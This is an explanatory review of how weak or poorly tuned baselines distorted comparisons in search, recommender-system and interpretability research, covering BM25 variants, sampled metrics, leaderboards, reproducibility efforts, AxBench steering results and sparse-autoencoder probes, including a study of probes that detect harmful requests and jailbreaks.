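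Trying more settings helps only if the search covers the right range of values. *Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022) compares three ways of searching and recommends at least 40 trials with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to choose the next setting. This is sensible advice for someone new to a method, but the search on MovieLens tried only eight settings and still beat baseline scores that had stood for years. By contrast, *Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* (2022) tried 20 to 50 settings per method, with ranges taken from earlier literature, and iALS, an old form of matrix factorization, got medium to modest scores. The study mentions recent work suggesting that iALS could do better with tuning for each dataset, and that unusual ranges might be worth exploring.

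### How much can unequal tuning distort a comparison?

In *Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models*, Shehzad and Jannach (2023) first checked what 21 relevant papers from five leading conferences in 2022 reported about tuning. Only two gave the hyperparameter ranges, the search procedure and the final settings for every method and dataset. Six did not describe how they had tuned the baselines, and four relied on default settings or on values from the original papers. Ten linked to working code, but none of that code included the baselines or the hyperparameter search. Shehzad and Jannach stress that poor reporting does not prove poor tuning, and they admit to similar gaps in their own earlier papers.

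Then they tested how bad the effect could be. They took seven neural recommenders and measured each one's nDCG@10 twice on three datasets, once with settings picked arbitrarily from plausible ranges and once after a search of 10 to 50 trials.

| | MovieLens 1M | Amazon music | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best neural model, untuned | 0.071 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Worst neural model, tuned | 0.100 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
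| Most-popular list | 0.162 | 0.013 | 0.045 |
| Best neural model, tuned | 0.300 | 0.056 | 0.149 |
| EASER, tuned | 0.343 | 0.086 | 0.164 |

The worst tuned model, a 2019 method called NGCF that is built on the network of users and items, beat the best untuned model on all three datasets. NGCF's inventors could have compared it with untuned versions of six recent neural methods and claimed a win on every dataset, even though it lost to a list of the most popular items each time. Tuning raised the MovieLens 1M score of Mult-VAE, the strongest neural method in Ferrari Dacrema's retest, from 0.006 to 0.294.

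The experiment probably exaggerates the usual harm, because few authors would pick a baseline's settings arbitrarily. Shehzad and Jannach reply that settings copied from another dataset, or left at a program's default, are also somewhat random. Researchers may do either, but a carefully chosen default is surely better than a random draw.

The linear model EASER is easier to run well. It has only one setting that matters, and even with a random value for that setting, it ranked about in the middle of the tuned neural models. A method like EASER is worth including in any comparison, because even a careless author would find it hard to get terrible results from it.

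### Which BM25?

BM25 is a simple baseline with two parameters and no training, yet *Old dogs are great at new tricks* (Mühleisen, Samar and colleagues, 2014) reported large differences in the quality of results from four search systems that all claimed to use it. The same year, Trotman and colleagues complained that papers often compared their methods with something merely similar to BM25.

Researchers have published many versions of the BM25 formula, but the choice of version probably isn't what made the systems differ. *Which BM25 Do You Mean?* (Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues, 2020) compared eight versions while keeping everything else the same, including how the program splits and processes words. AP on Robust04 ranged only from 0.2516 to 0.2571, and no two versions differed significantly there or on two other news collections.

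Text processing matters much more. Before ranking anything, a search program may apply stemming and drop very common words such as "the", called stopwords. Trotman and colleagues measured both effects on Wikipedia articles. After tuning, nine ranking formulas scored between 0.3406 and 0.3540. They then changed only the stemming and stopwords for one of the nine, a BM25 variant. Its score ranged from 0.2172, with an aggressive stemmer and a list of 988 stopwords, to 0.3549, with a stemmer that does little more than remove a plural "s" and no stopword list. Even without stemming, dropping the 988 words lowered the score from 0.3475 to 0.2999. A paper that reports its values of k1 and b but not its stemmer and stopword list omits the settings that can affect the score most.

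Other details add smaller differences. *Supporting Interoperability Between Open-Source Search Engines with the Common Index File Format* (2020) lists the ordering of documents with equal scores as one of them. *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (2023) reports that the BM25 that came with BEIR searched titles and body text as separate fields with equal weight. *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025) compares two ways for BM25 to handle the words of the query. Over six groups of test collections, the first averaged 35.1 on nDCG@10 and the second 34.3. But the second did better on BRIGHT and on an early TREC collection, so there may be no single correct BM25 for a benchmark to supply.

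Adding RM3 to BM25 makes tuning a much bigger job. Lin's grid for RM3 covered up to 50 documents, up to 50 added words and 11 weights for the original query, for a total of 27,500 combinations, compared with 760 for BM25 alone.

### Should authors copy published scores instead?

Rendle and colleagues would discourage researchers from following the usual advice to run as many baselines as possible, because every hurried run adds another unreliable number. They want researchers to take the baselines' scores from a standard benchmark on which many people have already tuned the known methods, so that everyone benefits from each person's expertise. They are not very worried that researchers will gradually fit their methods to one test set. After ten years of study, the methods still ranked in nearly the same order on the public and secret halves of the Netflix test data.

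MovieLens 10M was a standard benchmark too, so anyone who had followed this advice in 2018 would have copied 0.8197 for BPMF. Rendle and colleagues are aware of this problem, and ask for incentives to improve the baselines as well as for standard benchmarks. Outsiders can judge a published score partly by whether people who ran the method independently got similar results. For plain matrix factorization on the Netflix data, different teams using different training algorithms reached 0.8998 and 0.8985. On MovieLens, the same model had scores of 0.8256, 0.803 and 0.7830. That spread should have made readers suspicious, even without a new experiment.

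Someone also has to rerun the baselines. Rendle and colleagues found the MovieLens problem by doing this, and if everyone had copied the published scores, the error would still be there.

It therefore seems better to run the baseline oneself and check the result against the published score. Shehzad and Jannach did this, comparing their best scores with those from an earlier study that had used the same setup. They also left out several neural methods because the versions in their software framework scored roughly a tenth of what the original papers had reported, and they told the framework's developers. Without the published scores, they might have mistaken these broken versions for weak methods.

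Scores are comparable only if the tests are the same. The Netflix Prize tested systems on each person's latest ratings, which are harder to predict than a random selection. Many later papers split the Netflix data at random, so the contest's well-established scores can't serve as baselines for them.

### When the measure itself is wrong

Even a baseline with the right settings can get a misleading score. Many recommender papers save time by ranking the hidden item against a small random sample of other items instead of the whole catalogue. *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (Krichene and Rendle, 2020) showed that this shortcut can reverse the order of the methods being compared.

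In the paper's example, three recommenders each rank 10,000 items for five users. Each user has one hidden item, which is the only relevant one, so a user's average precision (AP) is 1 divided by that item's rank.

| Recommender | Rank of the hidden item for each user | AP, all items | AP, 99 sampled items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.010 | 0.630 |
| B | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0.010 | 0.336 |
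| C | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.101 | 0.325 |

C is the only one that puts a hidden item where a user would see it, and its true AP is ten times that of the others. It comes last in the sampled test because the sample contains only about one in every hundred items. If the hidden item is really 100th, 99 items rank above it, but on average only one of them is in the sample. The hidden item therefore comes first in the sample 37% of the time and is almost always near the top. The sampled test barely distinguishes 100th place from 2nd, although a user looking at a list of ten would see only the item in 2nd place.

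Repeating the test with new samples doesn't help, because the error is systematic. Changing the sample size can change the winner. A still leads with about 200 sampled items, but C leads with about 500. Krichene and Rendle found the same problem with real recommenders on MovieLens data, where the worst recommender scored best on the sampled measures.

They suggest estimating the true rank before computing the score:

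```
estimated rank = 1 + (n − 1) × (rank in sample − 1) / m
```

Here n is the number of items in the catalogue and m is the number sampled. With 10,000 items and 99 samples, first place in the sample stays first, but second place becomes 102nd and third becomes 203rd. The formula puts the methods in the right order more often, but it is very coarse, since it can't produce any rank between 1 and 102. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) makes a similar point about small samples and offers better estimates. Krichene and Rendle mainly advise avoiding sampling altogether.

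The original tests of CMN and NCF used this kind of sampling, and so did the retests that overturned their results. The retests still refute the original claims, but they are weaker evidence about which method would do best on a full catalogue.

Sampling also makes published scores harder to use. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) checks a well-known neural recommender whose inventors had ranked each hidden item against a sample of 100 others. The study calls sampled measures "problematic" but had to use them to compare its results with the original ones. It also reports scores on the full catalogue, and omits the sampled ones where it doesn't need that comparison.

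## Which remedies did the two fields try, and did they work?

Armstrong's group offered a remedy for weak baselines in July 2009, the same month it reported the problem. Search and recommender researchers later tried shared code, public leaderboards, and conference tracks for papers that rerun other people's experiments. They built most of what they proposed but had much more trouble getting others to use it, and there is even less evidence that published comparisons improved as a result.

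### Public databases of scores

*EvaluatIR* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) presented a website where researchers could upload the ranked lists a new method produced on a standard collection. The site scored the lists, compared them statistically with standard baselines and other people's uploads, and returned a link to a permanent results page. Authors could cite that page, and reviewers could use the site to check whether a claimed gain was measured against a weak system.

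Few new methods seemed able to compete with established systems, so Armstrong and colleagues warned that papers describing new methods would be "at risk of summary rejection". Not many authors took that risk, and Lin wrote in 2018 that EvaluatIR "never gained traction". Several similar projects had failed too. Lin still thought the idea was sound, but the site stored only the ranked lists, not the code that produced them.

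The later success of MTEB, the collection of results for embedding models, suggests that missing code was not the only problem. Labs that release embedding models benefit from ranking high on a public leaderboard. But in 2009, an author who had already shown a significant improvement over a baseline of their own choosing had little to gain from using EvaluatIR and might have lost the chance to publish.

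### Shared code and reference implementations

In 2015, TREC tried to collect code through "Open Runs", which let participants link a submission to the program that produced it. Participants did so for 79 submissions, using 19 code repositories. Voorhees, Rajput and Soboroff (2016), in *Promoting Repeatability Through Open Runs*, report that they could not recreate any of the submissions. Nine repositories had missing or incomplete instructions, five did not compile, and four were empty or did not exist. The researchers made a good-faith effort but deliberately not a heroic one, because ordinary users wouldn't. They suspect that some teams meant to add the code after the deadline and never did. Packaging an experiment takes a lot of work when teams have little time for it, and TREC could offer little in return except recognition.

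The Open-Source IR (information retrieval) Reproducibility Challenge, also in 2015, turned to the developers of search systems, who knew the programs best. *Toward Reproducible Baselines* (Lin, Crane and colleagues, 2016) describes how the developers of each of seven free search systems wrote a script that installed the system, indexed about 25 million web pages, ran 150 TREC topics and printed the scores. The developers chose their own baselines by asking what they would like to see in a paper that used their system.

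Four years later, Lin and Zhang reran the scripts on two servers, bought in 2017 and 2019 (*Reproducibility is a Process, Not an Achievement*, 2020).

| System and basic method | MAP in 2015 | Worked on the 2017 server | Worked on the 2019 server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucene, BM25 | 0.3029 | yes | no |
| MG4J, BM25 | 0.2994 | no | no |
| ATIRE, BM25 | 0.2902 | yes | no |
| JASS, BM25 | 0.2897 | yes | no |
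| Indri, query likelihood | 0.2870 | yes | no |
| Galago, query likelihood | 0.2853 | no | no |
| Terrier, BM25 | 0.2697 | yes | yes |

The failures had mundane causes. A newer compiler could not compile ATIRE's code, which JASS also needed. Lucene had relied on an undocumented feature of Java that no longer worked, and MG4J's download link was dead. Lin and Zhang got ATIRE and Lucene running on the newer server after some debugging, but they count both as failures because the scripts were supposed to work without help. Even a script that ran could produce a different score. Indri's score on the first 50 topics rose from 0.2597 to 0.2746, a difference that an author could easily have published as an improvement. A 2019 repeat of the challenge used Docker, a tool that packages a program with the software it depends on. This should prevent the compiler and Java problems as long as Docker itself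 still works.

Another weakness of the challenge was that all seven systems ran with default settings, because the developers could not agree on a fair way to tune them that was feasible before the workshop. Terrier's best method, which adds words to the query, scored 0.3422, significantly better than every other run. A researcher who took a BM25 score from the repository would therefore have had a reproducible baseline but not a strong one.

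Anserini has done better. It builds on Lucene, a free search library whose developers include paid staff at companies that depend on it, and adds the parts that TREC experiments need. Researchers can get reasonable untuned scores on standard collections by copying a few commands from the instructions, and Anserini also includes scripts for tuning. Lin argues for building on Lucene because no university group can maintain a search engine as well as its developers can.

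Anserini has also visibly affected comparisons. BEIR's BM25 scores come from Anserini, so anyone who copies them gets a competently run baseline. The 2019 survey found that weak baselines were still common in search, but it covered papers only up to 2018, when Anserini was about a year old. It is therefore little evidence against Anserini's effect.

Shared code can spread mistakes as well. *The tale of two MS MARCO* (Lassance, 2023) found that researchers had been using two versions of the MS MARCO passages. The second version, which spread mostly through a popular code base called Tevatron, added page titles to the passages. The titles revealed information about which passages were relevant, so scores on the two versions were not comparable. An author who followed good practice by using shared public code could still have had an unfair advantage over the official baselines.

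### Recommender toolkits

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues released the data, code and settings for all their tuned baselines. Other groups built RecBole and Elliot, toolkits that each combine many recommenders with common routines for preparing data, tuning and scoring. BARS publishes benchmark results along with the settings needed to reproduce them. With these tools, an author no longer has to write a nearest-neighbour baseline from scratch or invent a tuning procedure.

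There is little sign that toolkits changed what authors report. None of the 2022 papers that Shehzad and Jannach checked shared code for its baselines, nor did any of the papers in the 2025 study of intent-aware recommenders. Authors may have used a toolkit without saying so. But a toolkit can't ensure that authors search sensible settings, and its implementations of the methods may be wrong, as Shehzad and Jannach found with the one they used. A less careful researcher could have used the same framework to produce many weak baselines quickly.

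### Leaderboards

In 2018, Lin proposed a leaderboard where researchers would submit their whole system as a Docker package and the organizers would run it on test questions that nobody outside had seen. The leaderboard would show every new method next to the best existing ones and keep a working copy of each.

The MS MARCO leaderboards, which Lin helps to run, are less ambitious. Participants run their own systems and submit ranked lists, according to *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks* (Lin, Campos and colleagues, 2022). The test questions are public, but only the organizers have the answers. The score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A system gets 1 for a question if the right document comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/4 if fourth, and 0 if it is not in the list. By April 2022 the organizers had processed 161 submissions for passage ranking and 116 for document ranking.

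A yearly contest like TREC gives each team one chance, but a leaderboard stays open, so people can learn something about the hidden answers from every score. Most of the rules are meant to limit how much they can learn.

| Problem | What the organizers do |
|---|---|
| Teams submit slight variants and keep the luckiest | Allow two submissions in 30 days, and none that differ only in minor settings |
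| Teams combine other people's best lists, or mine old lists for hints | Keep all submissions encrypted, so that only the organizers can read them |
| Teams try a method under a made-up name and reveal themselves only if it does well | Require real names, which they can hide for up to nine months during blind review |
| Teams try to work out the answers from the scores | Distort the published scores in a way that keeps the ranking the same |

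Under these rules, MS MARCO can't publish its submissions for anyone to study, as TREC does. Because the scores are distorted, outsiders also can't properly test the differences between systems. Sharing code, which nearly everyone favours, becomes a problem too. If the leading team releases its program, others can rerun it with a different random seed (the number that sets a network's random starting point), and one of them may take first place by luck.

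In *MS MARCO*, the organizers (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) checked whether the rankings could be trusted. They ranked all the systems again 1,000 times, each time on a random set of questions drawn from the original ones, with repeats allowed. The leading document system stayed first in 91% of the trials and never fell below third. They then used TREC's more thorough judgments to rank the systems on 45 other questions, which every participant had answered without getting a score. The leader's average rank fell to about fifth or sixth of some forty systems. This could mean that teams had gradually fitted their systems to the main questions. But 45 questions is a small sample, and some of the rivals may have trained on TREC judgments from the previous year. The leading system also came from an institution with only two submissions, so repeated attempts can't explain its position.

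A leaderboard partly solves the original problem, because authors no longer choose which systems theirs are compared with. MS MARCO's organizers supplied baselines at the start, and every later system appears in the same list. Before that, researchers had mostly tested neural rankers on private data, data in other languages, or artificial data. In January 2019, a few months after the passage leaderboard opened, the first BERT ranker scored far above the previous best, and other teams soon reproduced the gain. This is the best evidence in either field that a remedy changed people's minds, including Lin's. But some of the credit belongs to the hundreds of thousands of training questions that came with the leaderboard, and to BERT, which appeared at almost the same time.

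### Competition for small gains

A leaderboard also encourages people to chase tiny improvements. Lin, Campos and colleagues (2021), in *Significant Improvements over the State of the Art?*, examined the ten systems that successively led the MS MARCO document ranking between August 2020 and February 2021. No later leader was statistically significantly better than the first until the fifth, even though the test had 5,793 questions. The tenth beat the ninth by 0.011, which was not significant by a t-test.

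Some of the new leaders were better in one respect and worse in another. The second leader found the right document for 16% of questions where the first had missed it, and missed it for 9% where the first had found it. But when both found it, the first ranked it about 7th on average and the second about 9th. Users who mainly want the answer near the top might have preferred the first system.

The small steps added up to a highly significant gain, with the tenth leader's MRR 0.052 higher than the first's. Armstrong's group had found no such accumulation in a decade of separate papers. A shared leaderboard compares each new entry with the current best, so even a modest gain is an improvement on a strong system.

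Near the end of the Netflix Prize, several of the top teams merged and combined hundreds of models to reach the target accuracy. Netflix tested some of the new methods and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

### Reproducibility tracks

In 2015, ECIR, the European search conference, asked for papers that reproduced earlier studies, and presented three of them. SIGIR and RecSys later opened reproducibility tracks too. Rendle and colleagues complained that careful work on old methods is hard to publish. These tracks address that complaint because researchers can now get credit for reruns that other reviewers would reject as unoriginal.

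But a rerun comes after the original paper, sometimes years later, and by then other authors may have adopted the method as a baseline, as happened with NCF. A track also doesn't stop later authors from choosing weak comparisons. Voorhees and colleagues describe a more direct arrangement at SIGMOD, a database conference. After a paper was accepted, its authors could have a committee member rerun the main results, and the paper then carried a "reproducible" label in the publisher's library. That check comes early, but it tests whether the results are repeatable, not whether the baseline was good.

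### Should conferences forbid weak baselines?

Lin thought that no tool would make much difference on its own, because researchers face a collective-action problem. Everyone would be better off if all of them changed, but anyone who changes alone is put at a disadvantage. Suppose a research group finishes five projects a year. Four beat a carelessly tuned BM25, but only one beats a tuned BM25+RM3. If the group alone uses the strong baseline, it publishes one paper while its rivals publish four, and its students have a harder time finding jobs. Requiring everyone to use the strong baseline would remove that disadvantage.

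He therefore wanted program chairs, who oversee the selection of a conference's papers, to "outlaw" weak baselines. They would state in the call for papers that methods like BM25, which only count words, do not qualify as competitive baselines. The review form would include a question about the quality of the comparisons, senior reviewers would check the answers, and the chairs would compare decisions across papers to keep them fair. Conferences already enforce rules against plagiarism and duplicate submissions, so the chairs would need no new powers.

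It is unclear whether any conference has adopted such a ban. KDD, a data-mining conference, took the milder step of counting reproducibility in a paper's favour. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues suggest that policies like this may be one reason researchers shared code for neural recommenders more often over time. Three of the four KDD papers in their sample were reproducible, compared with one of seven at RecSys. Yet the methods in those three KDD papers (CDL, CVAE and MCRec) lost to tuned baselines in most or all of their tests. The sample is tiny, but it shows that rewarding shared code does not by itself produce comparisons with strong baselines.

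The recommender studies from 2025 found that papers with poorly tuned baselines were still passing review, which suggests that any bans are either not widespread or not working. Search is doing better, at least where a benchmark such as BrowseComp-Plus supplies more than a BM25 score to beat.

Lin's ban would also make some useful papers harder to publish. He hoped that reviewers would give more credit to insight once wins became rare, but reviewers who dislike a modest score may reject papers like the one on DRMM. The list of unacceptable baselines would also need regular revision. BM25+RM3 was a demanding comparison in 2018, but by 2021 a cross-encoder was a fairer one on most of BEIR. A rule that dismissed plain BM25 everywhere would exclude a baseline that is strong on some specialized material, such as one of FormBench's patent collections.

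## How have interpretability methods fared against simple baselines?

Search researchers can score a system against the judgments of people who read the documents. Interpretability researchers have no comparable reference for what happens inside a neural network, so they have often judged a method by whether its output looks sensible. Two early papers showed how misleading this can be by applying the methods where there was nothing to find and checking whether the output still looked sensible.

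In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's decision. They replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, which erases everything it learned. Some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, still produced nearly the same picture. The picture looks convincing because it traces the object's outlines, but it can't explain a decision that depends on what the network learned.

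*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) applied a similar check to probes. A probe that predicts parts of speech from a model's activations may be detecting grammatical information in them, or it may have memorized which words are nouns. Hewitt and Liang therefore also trained probes to predict a random label for each word, such as 7 for every occurrence of "cat", which a probe can learn only by memorizing. Small neural network probes did well on both tasks. Linear probes did about as well on parts of speech but much worse on the random labels, so their success is better evidence that the activations encode grammar.

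These controls set the minimum score for a meaningful result. They don't show whether an interpretability method is useful, which depends on how it compares with other methods that could do the same job.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on two tasks: detecting whether a text involves a given concept, and steering a model to work the concept into its answers. The researchers took activations from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, open language models from Google with roughly two and nine billion parameters.

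For each of the four layers, they drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that lists SAE features with short descriptions written by a language model. They had GPT-4o-mini write texts that involve each concept, and used Gemma's ordinary answers to other instructions as negative examples. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. The test set also included harder negatives that use a related word in a different sense, such as a text about a bank that lends money when the concept is river banks.

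The detection metric is AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

For steering, the model answered ten everyday instructions per concept while the method tried to bring the concept in. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it responded to the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

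```
score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)
```

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0, as happens when a model writes incoherently about the Golden Gate Bridge.

Difference-in-means, one of the simplest methods in the test, subtracts the average activation over texts without the concept from the average over texts with it. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it. The difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length 1. To detect the concept, you take the dot product of a new activation and this direction, so (2.5, 4) scores 2.5. To steer the model, you add a multiple of the direction to the activation, so a strength of 3 turns (2.5, 4) into (5.5, 4).

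The prompting baseline is even simpler. A language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. The benchmark also includes several kinds of fine-tuning (further training of the model) and, for detection, a "bag of words" classifier that counts the words in a text and doesn't use the model.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
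|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | **0.894** |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning through edits to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with few added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (the researchers' new method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | **0.942** | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
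| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |

Prompting steered models much better than SAEs did. The gap was widest on the larger model, where prompting scored about 1.07 and SAEs less than 0.2. Favourable tuning can't explain prompting's lead, because the researchers tried 14 strengths for each steering method but only one untuned prompt for each concept. Difference-in-means also beat SAEs, though by less than the averages suggest. It won 58.7% of the concept-by-concept comparisons according to the paper's results table, or 61.6% according to its text.

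The most informative baseline for the detection task is bag of words, which scored 0.914 from word counts alone, within 0.03 of the best method. Most of what the leading methods detected was therefore already visible in the wording. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical biases in text written by a language model. A reader who saw only the scores of the activation-based methods would think that 0.94 was a considerable achievement.

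The linear probe was excellent at detection but nearly useless for steering. Evidently, a direction can separate two sets of texts without changing what the model writes.

Wu and colleagues reported that prompting beat their own method, ReFT-r1. They call ReFT-r1 competitive with prompting on the smaller model, which is fair for one layer (0.633 against 0.698 for prompting) but generous for the other (0.509 against 0.731).

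### What happened to the prompting score

AxBench's prompting score is a built-in baseline that later researchers have reused. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) takes the published prompting scores for both Gemma models. As a check, it also tests its own steering prompts, which average 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), on Gemma-2-9B. These scored 1.079, compared with AxBench's 1.075 and 1.072. Nobody had checked the MovieLens 10M baselines like this for five years. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026) reuses AxBench's template for writing the prompts.

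*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) presents an activation-steering method that outscored the prompting baseline and several versions of LoRA on one layer of each Gemma model. It uses an intervention trained to mimic the effect of a steering prompt on the model's activations. The method scored higher because its answers contained more of the target concept, but on the smaller model they were also noticeably less relevant to the question.

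The same paper also tests for additivity, as search researchers did, by applying activation steering on top of a prompt. On a separate instruction-following task, models followed instructions more accurately with both than with the prompt alone. Steering can therefore add something to a strong baseline, although it made some models less coherent.

Prompting may have an unfair advantage as a baseline for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that developers train language models precisely to follow prompts, whereas steering through features is "controlled damage". This doesn't matter to someone who just wants a chatbot to mention bridges, because they can use a prompt. It matters more to researchers looking for an alternative to prompting. Wu and colleagues mention that users can get around prompts with jailbreaks (inputs written to defeat a model's restrictions),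 but AxBench's steering test uses only ordinary instructions. A steering method could lose to prompting on that test and still be worth having if it held up against jailbreaks.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticizes the choice of concepts. They come from SAE features, so they are often very narrow, and they are not sorted by subject or generality. This choice should help SAEs because every concept has an SAE feature that supposedly matches it, but the match is poor when the feature's label is inaccurate.

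### Were the SAEs badly tuned?

The automatic labels for SAE features can be quite bad. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that identifies Italian places almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.989, but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone who trusted that label, amplified the feature and looked for researchers in the output would record a steering failure. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor SAE scores partly reflect such labels.

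Their own results support this. When they used the training examples to choose the SAE feature for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. Arad and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*. The features that respond to a concept in the input are often different from the ones that affect what the model writes. They proposed an "output score" to measure a feature's effect on the model's writing, and steering improved substantially when they dropped low-scoring features.

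This resembles the episode with xQuAD in search, where the new technique looked useless on strong systems until Akcay and colleagues tuned its own parameter. Jørgensen and Hansen took the argument further by labelling the features again, this time using tags that people had put on their posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums:

1. They ran the posts through Gemma-2-9B and recorded how often each SAE feature was active in each post.
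2. For every feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted the tag, such as "baseball".
3. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a low output score.
4. They kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag, and tuned the steering strength separately for each.

With these features, SAE steering on several forums scored roughly 0.6, about the same as LoRA in AxBench, where SAEs scored less than 0.2. It still fell short of prompting. The output score made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement came from choosing and labelling features by human tags. As a check, Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features under their Neuronpedia labels and got low scores, similar to those of AxBench's SAEs.

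The new SAE scores are not directly comparable with LoRA's score, which comes from AxBench's concepts, because they come from 50 well-matched pairs that favour popular topics. Prompting scored higher on these topics than on AxBench's, so LoRA might have too. The equivalent error in search evaluation is comparing two systems on different queries. LoRA can also learn any concept for which someone writes examples, whereas this procedure works only where the SAE has a good feature.

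Jørgensen and Hansen suggest another handicap, that AxBench used a single steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's objection to the scoring may be stronger. They found answers that plainly matched the intended topic but still got a concept rating of 0 from the language model judge.

AxBench's figure for SAEs is therefore too low as an estimate of what SAEs can do. Even the rebuttal leaves prompting in first place.

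### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs at detection in much more depth and took unusual care to make the comparison fair. They gathered 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or an athlete plays basketball. For each dataset, they trained probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of the text.

An SAE probe converts the activations into SAE features, keeps the 16 or 128 whose average activity differs most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and fits a logistic regression (a standard form of linear probe) to them. Using only a few meaningful features was meant to make the probe less likely to fit accidental patterns in the data. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers. The setting for each of these five methods was chosen from ten options.

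Kantamneni and colleagues then tested whether adding SAE probes helps someone who tries several kinds of probe on validation data and uses whichever does best. With plenty of training data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance on the test data fell slightly. An extra option can hurt because validation scores are noisy, so the probe that scores best on validation data may not be best on new examples.

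SAEs should have more of an advantage when data are poor, so the researchers made the data worse. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, and flipped up to half of the labels at random. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average under any of these conditions. (For the flipped labels, where validation data would mislead, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.)

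They also changed the test data in eight datasets, and logistic regression usually performed better on the changed data. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the best SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on text translated into French, because it responded to the English words and ignored the French ones entirely. A human reader would have labeled it the "living room" feature without suspecting this.

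### How a better baseline removed a gain

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier found, in 2024, that SAE probes were slightly ahead. They had used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, rather than its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

Much of that apparent advantage came from weak baselines. An ordinary probe that uses only the last token is at a disadvantage against one that uses every token. Bricken and colleagues had applied the same method to their baseline as to the SAE, taking the highest value of each activation dimension across all tokens. This works poorly on raw activations, where a single dimension seldom means anything by itself. Kantamneni and colleagues instead built a probe with two learned directions, one to weight each token and one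 to read off the answer. When they added it to the comparison, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

Using the same procedure for both methods therefore did not guarantee a fair test, because the procedure suited only one of them. The GMF baseline in recommender research had a similar flaw.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern in which promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers searched hard for a strong baseline. They write that "we really wanted SAEs to win", so this is a rare case of researchers tuning a baseline they hoped their preferred method would beat.

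SAEs had one clear success, which was exposing wrong labels in a well-known set of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single feature often conflicted with the labels, many of which turned out to be wrong. A majority vote of three language models contradicted 25% of the labels. On the mislabeled sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the faulty data. But the logistic regression could also identify suspicious labels, so finding the problem did not require an SAE.

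The study does not rule out better SAE probes. Other researchers had reported that SAE probes with several modifications did better on safety-related data, but they compared these only with last-token probes. Kantamneni and colleagues tested one of the modifications and found no significant benefit. They ask that anyone who improves SAE probes put equal effort into the baseline.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

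Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs and released the free collection of them that AxBench and Kantamneni and colleagues used. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team described a test on a task they cared about, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful.

They made the task hard on purpose. The training data contained four jailbreaks, and the final test used two others. Some harmless prompts in the training data quoted a harmful request only to ask how many words it contained. The final test replaced these with new kinds of harmless prompts, such as ones asking for synonyms of the request's key words.

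An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. The best single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature did much worse. Probes using several SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected.

They also suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, so they retrained some from scratch on conversations and fine-tuned others. This closed only about half of the gap. They then trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. AUROC on the new jailbreaks fell by 0.04 to 0.05 because the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

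The baseline scored 0.999 on this test, so no SAE could have beaten it by a visible margin. Smith and colleagues say they would have found a close result encouraging. They also say the probing result alone was too little reason to change course. But they considered it together with AxBench, the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, and failed attempts to use SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. On that combined evidence, they decided to give research on improving SAEs a lower priority, while keeping SAEs as a tool. They argue that if SAEs are a big step forward, good tasks for them should not be so hard to find.

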